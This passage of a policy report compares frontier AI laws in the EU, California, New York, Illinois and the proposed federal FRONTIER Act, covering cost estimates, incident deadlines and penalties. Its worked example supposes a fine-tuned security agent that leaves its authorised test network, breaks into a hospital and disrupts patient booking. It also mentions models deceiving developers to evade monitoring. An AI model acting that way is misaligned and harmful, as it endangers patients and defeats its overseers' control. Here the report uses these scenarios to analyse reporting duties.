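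The American laws exempt that start-up from their heavier duties. The EU's upper tier has no revenue test, so a small European company that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have the same duties as Google. The Act's preamble calls for simplified ways for small companies to comply, which could reduce their costs.

Cost and compute thresholds protect small developers only if all developers count cost and compute the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that how practical these thresholds are depends on how developers do the accounting. If one company counts failed training runs and another leaves them out, two similar models can end up on different sides of a threshold.

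The developer may pass the cost of its duties on to customers. If it spreads $10 million a year across 10,000 business customers, each pays $1,000, including those that use the model only for low-risk tasks. If each customer instead had to spend $20,000 on its own tests, the total would be $200 million. Having the developer test once and share the cost through its price is therefore much cheaper when customers would otherwise repeat the same test, but it doesn't help with tests that depend on how each customer uses the model. A developer that gives its weights away has no customers to whom it can pass on the cost.

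### The $600 billion figure

The largest number in the American debate comes from CCIA, the technology trade association. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. It was published in November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to a defence bill. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported a moratorium on state rules (S&P Global, 2025).

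About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener starts from a survey in which workers who used AI reported an average productivity gain of 15 percent. He then assumes that uniform rules would increase the use of AI in professional services by 20 percent, but he cites no evidence for how much state laws reduce that use. Multiplying the two percentages gives a gain of 3 percent on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

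The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate has a more serious problem. Wagener uses a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He credits the whole gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion.

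Wagener's estimates also depend heavily on his assumptions. His earlier paper, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), put the savings at up to $269 billion. By November, his estimate of the savings on contracts had fallen from $65 billion to $39 billion because he assumed a smaller productivity gain, while his estimate of the tax revenue had risen from $204 billion to $561 billion because he used a different growth forecast.

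CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, which would benefit from preemption. Broadband Breakfast observed in November 2026 that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. The figure also doesn't measure compliance costs. It covers all kinds of state AI law, most of which have nothing to do with the original developers of general-purpose models, and leaves out any harm those laws prevent.

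Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the litigation and compliance costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure doesn't measure actual costs, and most of these businesses use AI without developing it. He also cites a projection that a California privacy rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. That rule applies to companies that use AI in fields such as finance and employment, so the projection is better evidence of the cost of duties on users than of duties on developers.

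On the other side, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on a New York state senator's page, calls the costs of regulation "relatively modest" and trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and criticizes opponents for not even trying to estimate them. That criticism is fair for many opponents, but CCIA did produce an estimate, though an unconvincing one. The essay's point about trillion-dollar companies also doesn't show that the costs would be trivial for much smaller developers.

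### Delayed releases in Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and they reached iPhones there in April 2025. In September 2024 Meta released its Llama 3.2 models under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from directly using the ones that could process images.

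None of these cases is good evidence about the AI Act's duties for model developers, which did not apply until August 2025. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, but it was then in a dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. Still, the cases make it plausible that a company would withhold a model if it thought the AI Act's duties too costly or too uncertain. European customers would bear the loss, such as a software firm that had to build its hiring tool on a weaker model.

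To test for such an effect, a study would have to compare each developer's release dates in Europe and the United States before and after August 2025. It would also have to separate the Act's effects from those of privacy law, competition law and ordinary commercial reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing power. Companies' own explanations are weak evidence, because a developer that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame the rules for a delay.

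Governments outside Europe can also interrupt European access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models for everyone, including European customers.

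## One model under several laws

A company that releases a model worldwide has to satisfy several governments. Suppose a Californian company earned $2 billion last year and trained a language model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in the spring of 2028, when the main duties in every frontier law enacted so far will apply. It has signed all three chapters of the EU's Code of Practice.

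The FRONTIER Act would also count the company's revenue and AI spending over three years. If these were $3 billion and $4 billion, the company would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill, but not a very large one. It would also be a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, its model has thirty times the compute that triggers the duties for systemic risk.

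The table shows what each law requires of this company. The state entries come from the statutes, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come instead from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The last column follows the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

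| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published at release | Summary of training content | Report on the model and its catastrophic risks | Same as California | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Similar, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published | Published; must meet federal minimum requirements |
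| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Yearly audit |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold | None | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
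| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The rules in the last four columns would probably never all apply at once, because the bill would stop states from enforcing much of what their own laws require.

### Release

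The company has the most extra work in Europe. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the Code requires it to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company also needs a copyright policy, a training summary and documentation for customers. None of the three state frontier laws requires these, though a separate Californian law requires a summary of training data.

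In the United States, a developer can use one document to meet most of the disclosure requirements in all three states. Each accepts a system card, the long report that many developers already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. That information is nearly identical in each state and includes the model's release date, its intended uses and restrictions, the results of catastrophic risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part. If the developer makes the risk summaries machine-readable for Illinois, it can use the same file in the other two states.

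The states' requirements for safety frameworks are also similar. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as protecting the model's weights and responding to incidents, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California and Illinois. The federal bill would add minimum requirements and give the Commerce Department 180 days to write them.

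The European safety report has to cover more risks than the American ones. The Code's compulsory risks include harmful manipulation, but the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave it out and cover only very large harms. The company could therefore write the European report first and take the American summaries from it, but a report written for the American laws would be too narrow for the Code. The company would also have to prepare a public version, because the American laws require publication with justified redactions. Under the Code, it sends its full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to manage systemic risk.

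### A customer's fine-tuned version

Suppose a security firm then fine-tunes the model through the company's API, using 10^24 operations, to make it better at finding weaknesses in clients' networks. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the firm would become the provider of the modified model only if it used more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times as much.

By coincidence, 10^26 is also the American threshold, so the two tests give the same result for this model, but they would differ for others. If the original had taken 9 × 10^26 operations, a customer that used 2 × 10^26 to modify it would become a frontier developer in California but not a provider in the EU. If the original had taken 3 × 10^25, a customer that used 2 × 10^25 would become a provider in the EU and have no duties under the American frontier laws.

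California and New York make clear that a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The definitions in Illinois and the federal bill omit this wording. Because they count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, someone could argue that the security firm has trained a frontier model. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, since the same reading would also make a recruitment start-up a frontier developer. They could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

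The original developer may have new duties as well. Under the federal bill, offering a new fine-tuning service could count as a "substantial modification" of the model and require a new public report. The states let the developer decide, in its own framework, when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Under the Code, the developer has to decide whether its safety report needs updating.

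### A serious incident

Some months later, the security firm's agent leaves the network it was hired to test, breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down the booking system. Nobody told it to do this. The company learns of it at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

If nobody is hurt, the company probably doesn't have to report the break-in to any of the three states. Under their laws, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a break-in at one hospital's booking system is far below that level. Otherwise, the break-in would be reportable only if the model deceived its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the state definitions too, unless investigators found that kind of deception.

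The federal bill does not require an injury for a loss of control to be reportable, so the company would have to report within 72 hours. Under the Code, the company would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the agent seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Now suppose that a patient is injured because of the shutdown and others are still in danger. All five sets of rules then apply:

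- **Tuesday, 9 a.m.** The company must have alerted the police or another suitable authority, under all three state laws and the federal bill.
- **Wednesday or Saturday.** Its first report to the AI Office is due, depending on how badly the agent disrupted the hospital.
- **Thursday, 9 a.m.** Its reports to New York, Illinois and the Commerce Department are due.
- **The Tuesday two weeks after the first.** Its report to California is due.

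The company can meet every deadline by reporting to everyone within 24 hours. The state reports must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so one page could serve all three states and probably the Commerce Department. The AI Office requires more detail, including the chain of events, and follow-up reports until the company has resolved the incident.

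The state laws cover incidents "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models, and a lawyer might argue that the security firm's version is no longer one of them. The developer would be unwise to rely on that argument, because it hosts the modified model and can switch it off.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. If the company reported the injury ten days late to everybody, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in all. Under the federal bill, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $10 million. The EU's ceiling would be 3 percent of $2 billion, or $60 million, however late the report was. The federal maximum would reach that amount after 60 days.

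### A regulator's request for documents

After the incident, regulators want to know how the company tested the model. The Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, ask for access to the model and fine the company for refusing.

The state frontier laws mostly give regulators documents that the company has already written for them. In California, the attorney general can sue over a violation and seek documents through the ordinary legal process, but SB 53 contains no general power to demand a developer's test records. New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, can make rules that require further reports. In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask for the yearly audit report, but the company may redact trade secrets from the copy they receive.

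The federal bill is unclear on the same point. One clause would require a large developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce a redacted audit report, while another would require it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. For very large developers, the bill would more clearly let officials see the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials.

A single audit and report could probably serve both Illinois and the federal government if the auditor worked to the Illinois scope, which is broader. The Illinois audit covers everything in the section on frameworks and transparency reports, whereas the federal audit would cover only whether the company followed its own framework. Both texts share much of their wording on audits, including the bans on financial ties between auditor and developer and on payment that depends on the result.

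That report would show whether the company followed its procedures, but the European AI Office could also ask about the model's parameters, energy use and the origin of its training data. The company can reuse its test results in its reply, as long as it also supplies those details.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and China

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for developers of general-purpose models. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The company would still have to follow general laws, such as data protection law, and a business that used the model in a product would have to follow the rules of its own sector.

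South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and binds both developers and businesses that offer products or services built on AI. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria, so the example model meets the compute threshold. Companies with these duties must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. Foreign companies above certain size limits must also appoint a representative in the country. Whoever offers a generative AI product must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

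Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, covers businesses that develop AI or use it in their products or services. They are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance. For the company in the example, this means paying attention to official guidelines more than preparing documents.

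China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, put the duties on the service provider, meaning anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude development that does not lead to a public service there. If the company published its model's weights and a Chinese firm built a public chatbot on them, the Chinese firm would be the provider.

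China's rules resemble the use-based approach that US officials favoured in 2022, but they also require the provider of an AI service to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. The provider is responsible for the content that the service produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These rules make it hard for a foreign company to release a model in mainland China at the same time as elsewhere.

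### Patchwork or convergence

In July 2026, lawyers described the new Illinois law in nearly opposite terms. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) said that three states now used "the same core regulatory template". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws".

For the company in the example, the first description is more accurate. The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words and set the same thresholds for compute and revenue. This similarity is partly deliberate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul had complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments she signed in March 2026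 aligned it with California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft of the federal bill also closely tracked the state laws.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) extends the comparison to parts of the EU's AI Act, since all of these laws require developers to assess and document risks and report incidents. The laws do share this general approach, but their details are less alike, since the company still has to prepare several documents for the EU alone.

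Three states so far have frontier safety laws, and the second and third laws mostly require the company to send the same documents to more people. Supporters of federal preemption often describe a much larger problem. One supporter, in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork".

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is stronger as a prediction. The three laws are nearly identical today but could be noticeably different in five years. New York's AI office can add reporting duties without a new statute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. Courts in different states may also interpret the same words differently.

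Penalties can also add up even when the laws impose the same duties. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn of "cumulative penalty exposure", in which a single decision breaks several laws. One misleading statement in a system card could lead to separate cases in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

### How the laws could fit together

One option is for a government to accept compliance with another government's rules in place of its own. California and New York can already do this for incident reports. If their regulators decide that a federal reporting rule is at least substantially equivalent, a company can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Illinois accepts federal compliance for its whole Act, to the extent that the company meets the federal rules, but only if those rules also require equivalent independent audits. In all three states, breaking the chosen federal rule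 counts as breaking the state law, so the state can still penalise the company.

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, so the states have no federal law to recognise yet. None of the three state laws lets a company comply by following another state's law or the EU's. New York and Illinois could easily accept each other's incident reports, since their deadlines and definitions match. California could accept reports made for either state, because both states' deadlines are shorter than its own.

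Mutual recognition between countries is usually narrower, with each side keeping its own rules but accepting tests or certificates from the other's approved laboratories. The AI Act allows for such agreements with testing bodies abroad, but that provision concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the AI Office could agree to rely on tests by the British AI Security Institute, or by any verifiers that the United States licensed under the federal bill.

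That would work better for measurements than for judgements. Two regulators can accept the same result on whether a model broke into a practice network. They may still disagree about whether the company should release it, because the federal bill weighs a model's benefits against its risks, while the Code compares the risks with limits the company set beforehand. A very useful but fairly dangerous model might therefore be acceptable under the bill but not under the Code.

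Common technical standards would help developers avoid repeating tests. The state laws already require developers to explain how they use national and international standards, and the EU gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow its harmonised standards. If the states and the EU adopted the same method for testing cyber abilities, a company could run the tests once. But testing methods change quickly, and a standard that takes several years to agree may describe tests that are no longer adequate for the newest models.

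A federal floor would reduce the number of reports only if the states also accepted the federal report. A ceiling would leave the company with one American regulator but would block stronger state rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would end the states' power to decide the rules but give them a part in enforcement in return. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law, though a state case would have to pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation.

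Even the extent of the ceiling is uncertain, because the bill overrides laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* interprets this as overriding "new state laws", but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three existing laws as the bill's targets. If "new" means later than the bill, the company would still report the hospital incident to California, New York and Illinois. Congress could settle this by naming the laws it wants to override or by setting a cutoff date.

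Whichever reading is right, the company would still have to report to Brussels separately. A shared incident form would be one of the easier things for Washington and Brussels to agree on, because neither would have to accept the other's view of how much risk is acceptable. They would have to decide whether the form should include break-ins that injure nobody, which the Code and the federal bill both cover but the three state laws mostly do not.
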